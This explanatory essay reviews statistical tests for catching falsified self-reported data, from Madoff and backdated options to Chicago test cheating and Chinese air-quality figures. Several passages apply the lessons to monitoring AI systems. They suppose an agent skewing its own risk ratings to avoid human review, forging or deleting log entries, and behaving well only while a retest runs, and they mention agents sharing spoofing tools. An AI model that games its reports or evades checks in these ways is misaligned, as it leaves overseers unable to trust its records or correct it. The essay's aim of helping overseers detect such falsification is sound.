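In December 2008 the fund manager Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff claimed to use a strategy called split-strike conversion, which combines a basket of large US companies' shares with two kinds of option. The fund buys put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set level. It covers most of their cost by selling call options, which means giving up any gains above a higher level. If the two levels are 5% below and 5% above the current price,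 the options cancel only the part of a market move beyond 5%, so the fund's value should still rise and fall with the market in most months.

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, simulated this strategy over 215 months of market data. They compared the results with the returns reported by Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff.

| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average annual return | Annual volatility (standard deviation) |
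|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated split-strike strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 share index | 9.64% | 14.28% |

The average return was believable, but the volatility was less than a quarter of what the strategy produced. The chi-square statistic for too little variation is 214 × 2.45² / 10.72² = 11.2, whereas honest returns would give a statistic of 214 on average. An exact probability would mean little because the test assumes that monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, but a failure of either assumption could not explain so large a gap.

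The simulation also overstated the return on Madoff's strategy because it used the same market volatility to price both options. In reality, puts cost more and calls earned less. Realistic prices cut the simulated return by about five percentage points a year. Setting the two levels closer together would have steadied the fund but lowered its return further. Exceptional skill at picking shares could have made up the difference, but Bernard and Boyle point out that an investor with that skill would not have needed to buy so much protection.

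Others had noticed the problem years earlier, including the whistleblower Harry Markopolos, whose firm had sold a similar product. In an early complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, he noted that Madoff reported only three losing months out of 87. A fund with the simulated strategy's average and volatility would typically have about 33 losing months. The strong market of the 1990s would have reduced that number, but hardly to three.

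Markopolos sent the SEC versions of his complaint about Madoff's fund in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". One was that the fund's returns had a correlation of only 0.3 with the market. Bernard and Boyle later calculated that the correlation should have been above 0.7 under ordinary market conditions. Markopolos also argued that Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed. In 2001 Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reported that traders and other money managers doubted the consistency of the returns.

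The SEC's inspector general later examined why none of this had worked. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008, which led to two investigations and three examinations. The SEC never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent party. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the depository that holds US shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, they drafted a request to another regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. A financial institution that Madoff said handled his trades reported no activity in the account, and nobody followed up.

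The SEC staff were inexperienced and mostly looked for other offences. Some also distrusted Markopolos. One investigator wrote, "I have some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). Markopolos told Congress that perhaps one of the SEC's 3,500 employees understood Madoff's strategy, as *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports. Madoff then cited the failed inquiries to reassure hesitant investors.

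Statistics therefore helped to start the inquiries, and similar doubts kept several private firms from investing, but only a confession exposed the fraud. Bernard and Boyle used their calculations to explain it afterwards. An overseer who doubts an AI system's report could easily repeat the SEC's 1992 mistake by asking the same system to fetch the server logs that would confirm it.

### Options granted on the best possible day

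A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. A company can make the option more valuable by backdating it, which means pretending to have granted it on an earlier day, when the price was lower. Backdating resembles the misattribution found in AI research papers, because the price is real but comes from a different day than the actual grant.

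Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, studied 5,977 stock option grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002 and found that share prices tended to do unusually badly before the grant date and unusually well after it. Timing grants around company news could explain at most part of this pattern, because some of it came from movements in the whole market, which executives could hardly have predicted. Lie concluded in 2005 that companies must have chosen the dates retroactively, as *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* recounts.

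Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. For each of 39,888 grants, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before the grant from its return in the 20 days after. If nobody manipulates the dates, about half of these differences should be negative. Suppose instead that a fraction p of grants are manipulated and always have a positive difference. The fraction of negative differences, q, then comes only from the honest grants:

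q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

About 43.2% of the differences were negative, which gives an estimate of 13.6% manipulated. Randomly chosen dates at the same companies gave slightly more negative differences than positive ones, so assuming an even split did not inflate the estimate.

| Grants to top executives, 1996–2005 | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled, at the market price | 18.9% |
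| The same, before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| The same, from that date, reported within two business days | 7.0% |
| The same, from that date, reported late | 19.9% |
| Any grant reported within one day | 0.3% |

The last row is a control, because a company that reports a grant within a day has almost no opportunity to backdate it. The estimate there falls nearly to zero, so granting options just before good news or after an ordinary fall in the share price probably explains little of the pattern.

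The method estimates how common manipulation is but cannot identify the manipulated grants. If the estimate is right, only about 24% of the grants with a positive difference were manipulated, so accusing a company because of one such grant would usually be wrong. A company whose ten grants all had positive differences would be much more suspicious, since that would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

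Statistics did start the investigations into option backdating. Posner, in *New study from Professor Lie on option backdating*, credits Lie's work with triggering much of the scrutiny, and a senator called it "groundbreaking" at a 2006 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 109-1072*). By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under investigation by the SEC or the Justice Department. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies they sampled, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant. Even if all 257 companies were guilty, about eight in nine of the estimated manipulators were not known to be under review or investigation.

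Faster reporting probably did more to prevent backdating than the threat of detection. The SEC introduced the two-day deadline in August 2002, before Lie published the 2005 study. But the difference between 7.0% and 19.9% may exaggerate the deadline's effect, because honest companies may also be more likely to file on time. AI evaluations could use a similar deadline. If a developer had to send each score to an overseer within minutes of a run, it could not hold scores back until it had several and then choose which one to call official.

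### The missing small losses

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that often own assets with no market price. Their managers estimate what these assets are worth, so they may be tempted to report a small loss as a small gain. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) assumed that the distribution of honestly reported returns would be smooth at zero. They pooled monthly returns across funds and found far more small gains than small losses. The study covered more than 4,200 funds, and Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008) put the share of distorted returns at nearly 10%.

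The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool combined returns over two months, which suggests that managers who overstated returns in one month had to reverse the overstatement in the next.

Later researchers found that the same gap can arise innocently. Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, pointed to performance fees, which managers deduct from gains but not from losses. A 20% fee turns a 1% gain into 0.8% but leaves a 1% loss unchanged. It squeezes gains between 0 and 1.25% into the range from 0 to 1%, so returns just above zero become 25% more common. In returns before fees, the gap vanished for funds that mainly trade shares and shrank for funds with assets that are harder to sell. Some of the remaining gap may also be innocent, since mutual funds that own few shares have one too, even though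 their managers cannot manipulate the prices.

Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, identified another cause of the gap using confidential data on Australian pension funds. The regulator's records separated changes in the value of a fund's assets from income such as dividends and interest. A manager who inflates valuations would distort the changes in value, but their distribution was smooth. The gap appeared only after Chan added the income, because funds whose assets had lost value tended to receive more of it, which lifted many small losses just above zero. Chan found a similar gap in the returns of ordinary US shares, where misreporting is impossible because the returns come from public closing prices.

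This does not clear the hedge funds, because fees and dividends continue before an audit and so do not explain why the gap disappeared then. The two-month result is weaker evidence, because Chan showed that the effect of income also fades over longer periods.

Changes in the law provide better evidence of misreporting. The SEC required most hedge funds to register in 2004, a court overturned the rule in 2006, and new rules brought registration back in 2011. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019) measured two suspicious patterns, the gap at zero and unusually high December returns, and used already registered funds as a comparison. The patterns weakened in funds that had to register and strengthened in those that later withdrew. They weakened more in funds that hired or changed auditors. Withdrawal was voluntary, so the funds that left may have differed in other ways.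 But registration should not by itself change how dividends or performance fees affect returns.

Bollen and Pool's test was thus good evidence that some managers misreported, but it overstated how many. Chan notes that Bollen and Pool had estimated more than 20,000 manipulated returns in a single database, while the SEC examined only 321 hedge fund managers in 2006. In AI monitoring, a cluster of scores just above a pass mark would be ambiguous in the same way, because the developer may have falsified them or may have stopped improving the system once it passed.

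### Predicting which funds face charges

Bollen and Pool next tested whether suspicious returns could predict fraud charges. Luce (2010), in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*, describes a sample of 8,770 funds from 1994 to 2008, 195 of which had faced SEC enforcement or investor lawsuits. The researchers separated misreporting from offences such as insider trading, which do not necessarily involve false returns.

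Their warning signs included the gap at zero and returns that bore little relation to any known investment strategy. They also looked for returns that were too smooth, and for managers who reported gains at once but spread losses over several months. Other warning signs suggested that returns were made up, such as too few losses and long strings of identical returns, according to Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010). Madoff's record would have triggered several of these warnings.

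A single flag separated the groups only moderately. According to Luce, 51% of funds charged with misreporting had "random returns", presumably the flag for returns unrelated to any strategy, compared with 23% of funds with no known violation. Combining all the flags into one score worked better. Bilney (2013), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, reports that the combined score detected almost 50% of the funds charged with misreporting, with a false-positive rate of 10% among the other funds.

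Applying that threshold to the whole sample would flag about 860 funds with no known violation and at most about 100 charged with misreporting, because so few funds in the sample had been charged. Some of the 860 may have been undetected frauds, as Bollen suggested, so the actual false-positive rate could be lower. But the test may catch a smaller share of undiscovered frauds than of known ones, since regulators and investors are more likely to notice the obvious ones.

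The study explained cases that were already known, but it supported the kind of screening that the SEC had introduced after Madoff's arrest to choose which funds to examine. A flag that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if examiners use it only to decide where to look first.

### Earnings that round up

US companies usually report their quarterly profit per share to the nearest cent. A company that earned 49.4 cents a share reports 49, while one that earned 49.5 reports 50. If managers regularly adjust the accounts to reach the next cent, the tenths digit of the unrounded figure will rarely be a 4.

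In honest accounts, that digit should be a 4 about 10% of the time. A run of 20 quarters without a 4 is unremarkable, since it would happen by chance 12% of the time. Over 80 quarters, or 20 years, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,600. But a regulator that screened several thousand companies could still expect to find about one honest company with such a record.

The SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, a programme that searches companies' earnings per share for signs of accounting violations. The cases concerned Interface, a carpet manufacturer, and Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank. Interface made manual adjustments without supporting evidence in five consecutive quarters of 2015 and 2016, according to Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020). The adjustments changed its expenses for bonuses, consultants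 and share-based pay, and raised earnings by two to four cents a share. Stempel reported for Reuters that Interface was fined $5 million and Fulton $1.5 million. Neither company admitted or denied wrongdoing.

Data analysis started both cases, and the accounting records then supplied the evidence. It is less clear how much the rounding test contributed. GlobeNewswire's *Shareholder Alert* (2020) says the Interface investigation covered the company's "rounding practices", but Mondaq (2020) notes that the SEC did not disclose which data points attract its attention, which makes it impossible to calculate a false-positive rate for the programme. The adjustments at Interface were also much larger than the half cent that rounding can hide. A shortage of fours may be most useful as a sign that managers are aiming for a target, which could lead an investigator to bigger changes elsewhere in the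 accounts.

### Benford's law in audits

Auditors also use Benford's law, under which low first digits are more common than high ones. Company payments often suit it because they range from a few dollars to millions. An auditor can check thousands of payments in seconds, then look at the invoices for those starting with any digit that appears more often than expected.

In a well-known Arizona case, a court convicted Wayne James Nelson, a manager in the state treasurer's office, of trying to defraud the state of nearly $2 million. Nelson had written 23 cheques to a fake supplier, all for less than $100,000. Of these, 21 began with 7, 8 or 9, whereas under Benford's law only about 15% of amounts would begin with one of those digits. The accountant Mark Nigrini later used the cheques to show how the law could expose invented payments. He did so after the fraud was known, and the pattern is easier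 to see once someone has separated the false cheques from the honest ones.

In a full ledger, the result depends on how many payments are false. Suppose a company makes 5,000 honest payments that follow Benford's law, and an employee adds 50 false ones just below a $10,000 approval limit, all starting with 9. The chi-square statistic for the nine digits would rise from an average of 8 to about 18, a level that honest payments exceed only about 2% of the time. With ten false payments, it would average 8.4, too small a change for the auditor to notice. Fifty honest payments for a $95 subscription would have the same effect as the 50 false ones.

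The law had already failed to detect made-up numbers in some early laboratory experiments. It would also have been the wrong test for most of the frauds in this section. Backdated options used genuine market prices, so their digits were genuine too. Interface changed a handful of expense entries, far too few to alter the digit pattern in a large company's ledger. The law also can't reveal a debt or payment that a company leaves out of its accounts, unless the company omits enough of them to change the digit pattern in the remaining entries.

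## What have the tests caught where people report on themselves?

Schoolteachers in Chicago, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and city officials in China all helped produce records that determined their own rewards or their clients' penalties. They knew which figures would cause trouble and could change them before anyone else saw them. Researchers found suspicious patterns in all three sets of records. In each case, someone also measured the same thing independently, which gives a good idea of how accurate the suspicions were.

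### Chicago's answer sheets

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice exam called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The results mattered much more after 1996, when the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up a year. Staff had ample opportunity to interfere, because schools received the papers a week or two early, and after the exam teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint answers.

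Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched eight years of answers for classrooms where staff had probably cheated. Cheating should make scores jump one year and fall back the next, because the pupils have not learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked classrooms by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

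A class that ranks 0.97 this year and 0.05 the next has a swing of 1.84, close to the maximum of 2. A class in the middle both years has a swing of 0.5.

Cheating should also leave unusual patterns of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's other scores and background to estimate how likely that pupil was to choose each answer. They then looked for unlikely blocks of identical answers. It is normal for ten bright pupils to all answer the first five questions correctly, but much stranger for 15 weak pupils to all give the same correct answers to the last five, which are usually the hardest. Jacob and Levitt also looked for answers that agreed too closely, either across the whole exam or on just a few questions, and for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

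Odd answers and large score swings can each have innocent causes, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they occurred together. In most classrooms, the two had little to do with each other, and these classrooms served as the null model. Large swings rose sharply among the classrooms with the oddest answers, and Jacob and Levitt counted only this excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1–2.1% of classrooms on any one test, and in 3.4–5.6% on at least one of the four tests given each year. With the strictest cut-offs, the excess was only about a fifth of the classrooms with the oddest answers, so accusing teachers based on the answers alone could often have been wrong.

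The true rate of cheating was probably higher. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to see what their method would miss. When they corrected a block of six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases, and when they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4%. Scattering the corrections cut these rates to 34% and 2%. But the method wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had raised half the pupils' scores by six questions without cheating.

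In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the exam, specially trained district staff gave pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so the economists chose suspect classrooms based on the 2002 score gains and answers.

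| Classrooms retested | Reading gain on the original exam | Change in reading on the retest | Change in maths on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers and large gains (51) | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers only (21) | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips (4) | 26.2 | −6.8 | No retest |
| Large gains only (17) | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (24) | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

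Pupils typically gain about 15 points a year, so the prime suspects lost more than a year's progress in reading within a month. Some fall was to be expected even without cheating. Staff told pupils that the retest would not affect them, which may have reduced their effort, and unusually high scores tend to drop on a second attempt. But both effects should also have lowered scores in classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers. Maths gives the fairest comparison, because those classrooms had originally gained 28.8 points, almost as much as the prime suspects' 30.0. On the retest, the classrooms with ordinary answers lost 3.3 points, while the prime suspects lost 10.7.

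The retest also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. Classrooms in the top 1% on this measure lost about ten points more than others. Identical blocks of answers, which look like strong evidence of cheating, predicted a fall of only about three points, and the evidence for even that was borderline. Jacob and Levitt had originally given all four measures equal weight. An overseer of AI systems would also struggle to weight different clues without some confirmed cases to learn from.

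District staff then investigated the 29 classrooms with especially large falls, studying erasures and visiting schools. According to the Chicago Maroon, the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor good reason to please it. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors probably made up readings instead of taking them.

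*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings with "backchecks", in which engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the existing system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. 7% of the auditors' readings exceeded it, compared with 59% of the backchecks.

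Readings can cluster just under a limit without being falsified. Factories may clean up only as much as the law requires, or a sympathetic regulator may set a limit that most of them can just meet. In either case, the backchecks would have clustered under the limit too, but they did not. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one, so some auditors may have made clean factories look dirtier than they were.

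The researchers then tested whether different incentives would produce more honest reports. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system, in which

- the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers backchecked a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

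Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the reformed auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks. Better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the improvement, because auditors who worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed one.

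The reformed factories got all four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. But the payments began at the same time for everyone in the reformed group, so something else could have caused the jump.

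Factories also polluted less once their auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions seem to have come mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

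### China's blue-sky days

Chinese cities reported their own air pollution to the central government, which called any day with a pollution index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". From 2006 to 2010, a city needed blue-sky days for 85% of the year to get full marks for air quality in a national ranking, and environmental performance affected officials' chances of promotion. A reading slightly over the cut-off was therefore much worse for local officials than one slightly under it.

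Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for falsification with ten years of confidential daily data. Their method estimates how common readings are immediately below the cut-off (f₋) and immediately above it (f₊), then takes the difference between the logarithms:

θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

Honestly reported readings should be about equally common just above and just below the cut-off, which gives a θ near zero. If readings are twice as common just below the cut-off as just above it, θ is −0.69.

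This test looks for a sharp break in the readings at 100, which is more specific than the clustering in Gujarat. A city can honestly get more days under the cut-off by closing factories or restricting traffic, and its readings may then cluster below 100. But those readings should form a smooth hump, because no city controls the weather well enough to stop its pollution at exactly 100. A sharp break appears when readings are altered, for example from 102 to 99.

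Ghanem and Zhang tested the measured concentrations instead of the index, because the index formula can itself create breaks. They found a significant break in the figures for PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested. About six would be expected by chance. They found almost no breaks when they repeated the test at two arbitrary cut-offs, one lower and one higher, where officials had nothing to gain.

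Sulphur dioxide caused only 9% of the days over the cut-off, so most cities had little reason to falsify its readings, yet the test still flagged 26 cities. Sulphur dioxide may have been the main pollutant in some of them, but the test may also flag honest data more often than it should. An earlier study of 37 cities, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, adds evidence about motive, since it found that the break in the index grew after 2003, when the number of blue-sky days began to count towards a national award.

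A second method compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rainfall. The people who ran the weather stations had no stake in the pollution figures. In nine pairs, the reported pollution differed more than it should have, mostly on clear days with little wind. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that officials falsified figures when residents were least likely to notice, since residents would not believe a good report on a day of thick smog. The comparison relies on neighbouring cities having equally clean air in the same weather, but they may not if, for example, one is closer to the sea.

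A break can show that a city probably changed its figures, but not how often. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (2020), Ghanem, Shen and Zhang later estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year. A break test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would shift the whole distribution without creating a break.

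Stronger evidence came when the central government automated the monitors. In 2012 the environment ministry announced a system that would send readings to the central government and the public in real time. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* notes that the system stopped local officials from reporting only the cleaner days or hours. Cities switched over on different dates, so researchers could compare the figures just before and after each switch. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If earlier falsification caused the whole increase, the old figures had understated pollution by about a quarter.

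The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports an average increase of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of the 123 cities but statistically significant in only 33, so it is weak evidence against most individual cities. The new instruments could also have given higher readings than the old ones. However, online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests residents had not known how bad the air was.

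An increase this large also suggests that falsification extended well beyond readings near the cut-off, because changing 102 to 99 on a few dozen days would barely affect a city's yearly average. The two studies cover different years, but the break test probably caught only the most visible falsification.

### From answer sheets to AI logs

An AI system that writes its own log may have the same kind of threshold, motive and access. Suppose an agent rates the risk of each of its actions from 0 to 100, a person reviews anything rated 70 or above, and the agent can finish its task faster by avoiding review. Its log contains 60 ratings between 68 and 71, of which 45 are below the threshold. If honest ratings were equally likely to fall on either side, a split this uneven in the agent's favour would occur about 7 times in 100,000. But the ratings may be honest if the agent chose actions that were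 just safe enough to avoid review, much as a Chinese city could close a factory. To find out, an overseer would have to rate a sample of the actions independently, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

AI companies that choose and pay their own outside evaluators are a closer parallel to Gujarat's original system. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to report that an AI model passed, even if the model has falsified nothing.

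The findings about people don't fully apply to AI, partly because of scale. Chicago's teachers probably had to alter answer sheets by hand, which encouraged shortcuts such as giving many pupils the same run of answers. Extra work may also have discouraged cheating, since mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils took two different versions of the exam, were 65% less likely to show signs of it. A program can rewrite a million log entries almost as easily as one, so it doesn't need shortcuts. Large logs give the overseer more data to test, but some thresholds produce very few results. An AI model may face a particular pass mark only a handful of times, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had up to 3,650 daily readings for each city.

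An AI system could also falsify data more skilfully than the teachers who cheated in Chicago. The best clue there was that pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher could have avoided this by correcting only the answers each pupil would probably have got right with a little more knowledge, but few had the time or data to work out which those were. An AI system with access to earlier logs might have both, and could make its false entries follow the same patterns as the real ones.

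People also tend to adapt slowly. Chinese cities' figures showed a break at the same cut-off for years, even after outsiders had begun to question Beijing's figures in 2008. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors in Gujarat became more honest at factories under the old system after an unexpected backcheck there. AI agents can share what they learn much faster, as OpenAI's agents did when they passed spoofing tools around on a message board. A clue that exposed one agent's false records might therefore not expose another's.

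Retesting should be easier with AI systems than with schoolchildren. Chicago could afford to retest no more than 120 classrooms, although Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 cheated each year. An overseer can run the same version of a model hundreds of times, without a wait of weeks in which it might forget what it knew. But an AI system would be both the suspect and the test-taker, whereas in Chicago the staff were the suspects and the pupils took the retest. A retest could still expose an inflated score, since recognising the retest would not help the system solve problems that are too hard for it. It would be much less useful if the system had deleted forbidden actions from its log, because a system that recognised the retest could behave well until it was over.

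## How often do the tests flag honest data?

Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 batches of logs, and 10 of them contain falsified entries. A forensic test detects 80% of the falsified batches and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will catch 8 of the 10 falsified batches but also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about 7% of the batches it flags will contain falsified entries.

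If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When falsification is rare, reducing false positives helps far more than improving detection. Even if a test caught all 10 falsified batches, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 8 but flagged only 0.1% of honest batches, 44% of its flags would be correct. An unflagged batch is almost certainly honest, but mainly because nearly all batches are. Passing the test raises the chance that a batch is honest from 99.9% to 99.98%.

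*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for computer break-ins. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be right. Axelsson also cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most of them stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

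One remedy is to flag a batch only if it fails two tests. If both tests have the error rates above and their errors are independent, this rule flags 64% of falsified batches and 0.01% of honest ones. The overseer then catches about 6 of the 10 falsified batches and raises about one false alarm, so 86% of the flags are correct.

Tests on the same record are seldom independent, because one innocent cause can trip several of them. Readings from a thermometer that records only whole degrees may fail both a test for repeated values and a test for too little variation. If half of the honest batches that fail one test also fail the other, there would be about 50 false alarms, and only 11% of the flags would be right. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as a record from another machine.

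### Experiments with known fabrications

Fraud cases can't provide a false-positive rate, because nobody knows for certain which of the other datasets are honest. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, describes two experiments that tried to solve this problem by asking researchers to fabricate data. The genuine data came from the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, so no single laboratory had much to gain from cheating.

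In the first experiment, researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned in a question to pull people's estimates towards it. The second used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower if the word names a different colour. Each researcher invented average reaction times and standard deviations for 25 participants under two conditions. The researchers received €100 for taking part, and the three whose invented data were hardest to detect could win another €100.

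| Test | AUROC, anchoring (36 genuine, 39 fabricated) | AUROC, Stroop (21 genuine, 28 fabricated) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Fisher test | 0.50–0.52 | Not used |
| Similarity of standard deviations | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Size of the effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Correlations between measurements | Not used | 0.55–0.83 |
| First digits (Benford's law) | Not used | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | Not used | 0.38–0.51 |
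| Several tests combined | 0.58–0.68 | 0.96 |

The reversed Fisher test, which looks for too many p-values near 1, did no better than guessing. When applied to differences between men and women at a threshold of 0.01, it flagged 12 of the 39 fabricated anchoring datasets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones, a false positive rate of 17% instead of the nominal 1%. The four p-values in each dataset may not have been independent, which could explain some of the excess. The earlier *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015) reported a smaller gap, with 8% of presumably genuine results flagged at a nominal 5%.

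A similar test had worked on Förster's data, in which the averages fell too close to a straight line. Hartgerink suggests that the outcomes differed because the participants' spreadsheet showed them the result of each comparison as they typed, so they could make it look ordinary. Someone who invents experiments one at a time is less likely to notice a pattern that appears only across many of them.

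The test for overly similar standard deviations flagged 9 of the 39 fabricated anchoring datasets and none of the 36 genuine ones. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%. The researchers also chose this version of the test after their original one had failed. The original version relied on the assumption that answers in miles and answers in numbers of births had the same underlying spread after standardisation. It flagged every dataset, genuine or fabricated, with one measure of similarity and none with another.

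In the Stroop experiment, the same kind of test separated the fabricated datasets from the genuine ones perfectly. But every dataset, genuine or fabricated, had a p-value of 0.006 or lower. At the usual thresholds of 0.05 or 0.01, an overseer would have accused all 21 honest laboratories. The test was useful only because the researchers had genuine data for comparison.

Benford's law did even worse on average reaction times, which cover too narrow a range for it. The test flagged all 49 datasets, and the fabricated ones fitted the law better than the genuine ones. Last digits, which had been very informative in the radiobiology notebooks, separated the two groups no better than chance. At most two of the 28 fabricated datasets failed any one last-digit test, as did two of the 21 genuine ones.

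The simplest successful test was whether the effect was too large. Only three of the 28 fabricated Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, compared 70 psychology papers retracted for false data with 366 similar papers and found some support for this test. The typical difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. Of the 36 retracted papers with enough data to test individually, 19 had significantly larger effects than their comparison papers.

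The other tests did poorly at telling retracted papers from comparison papers. The reversed Fisher test flagged 3% of the comparison papers and none of the retracted ones. About 98% of averages passed the GRIM test in both sets of papers, though Crone often had to estimate the sample size of each group, which makes that result less reliable. The retracted papers may also reflect the habits of a few people, because many came from social psychology, the field of the prolific fabricator Diederik Stapel.

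### Innocent regularity in machine data

People in psychology studies differ from one another, but computers often do exactly the same thing many times. Honest machine records can therefore be more regular than any null model based on independent random noise would predict.

*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined 575,061 sessions from a system that stores files across many computers. The sessions contained only 589 different combinations of event counts, and 99.96% of sessions shared their combination with at least one other. In 98% of sessions, even the complete sequence of events matched another session's. A test that treated duplicate sequences as evidence of replay would flag almost the whole log.

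Several ordinary features of software produce such patterns:

| Honest cause | What the record shows | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Caching, or reusing a stored answer | Identical outputs, often with very short response times | The cache's own log |
| A fixed seed, which makes a program repeat the same "random" choices | Repeated runs with identical scores | New runs with different seeds |
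| A scheduled heartbeat, or "still running" signal | Entries at exact intervals | The schedule |
| Automatic retries | The same request several times, often evenly spaced | Request identifiers and error messages |
| Default values | Many zeros or other fixed numbers after a sensor fails | The sensor's documentation and fault log |
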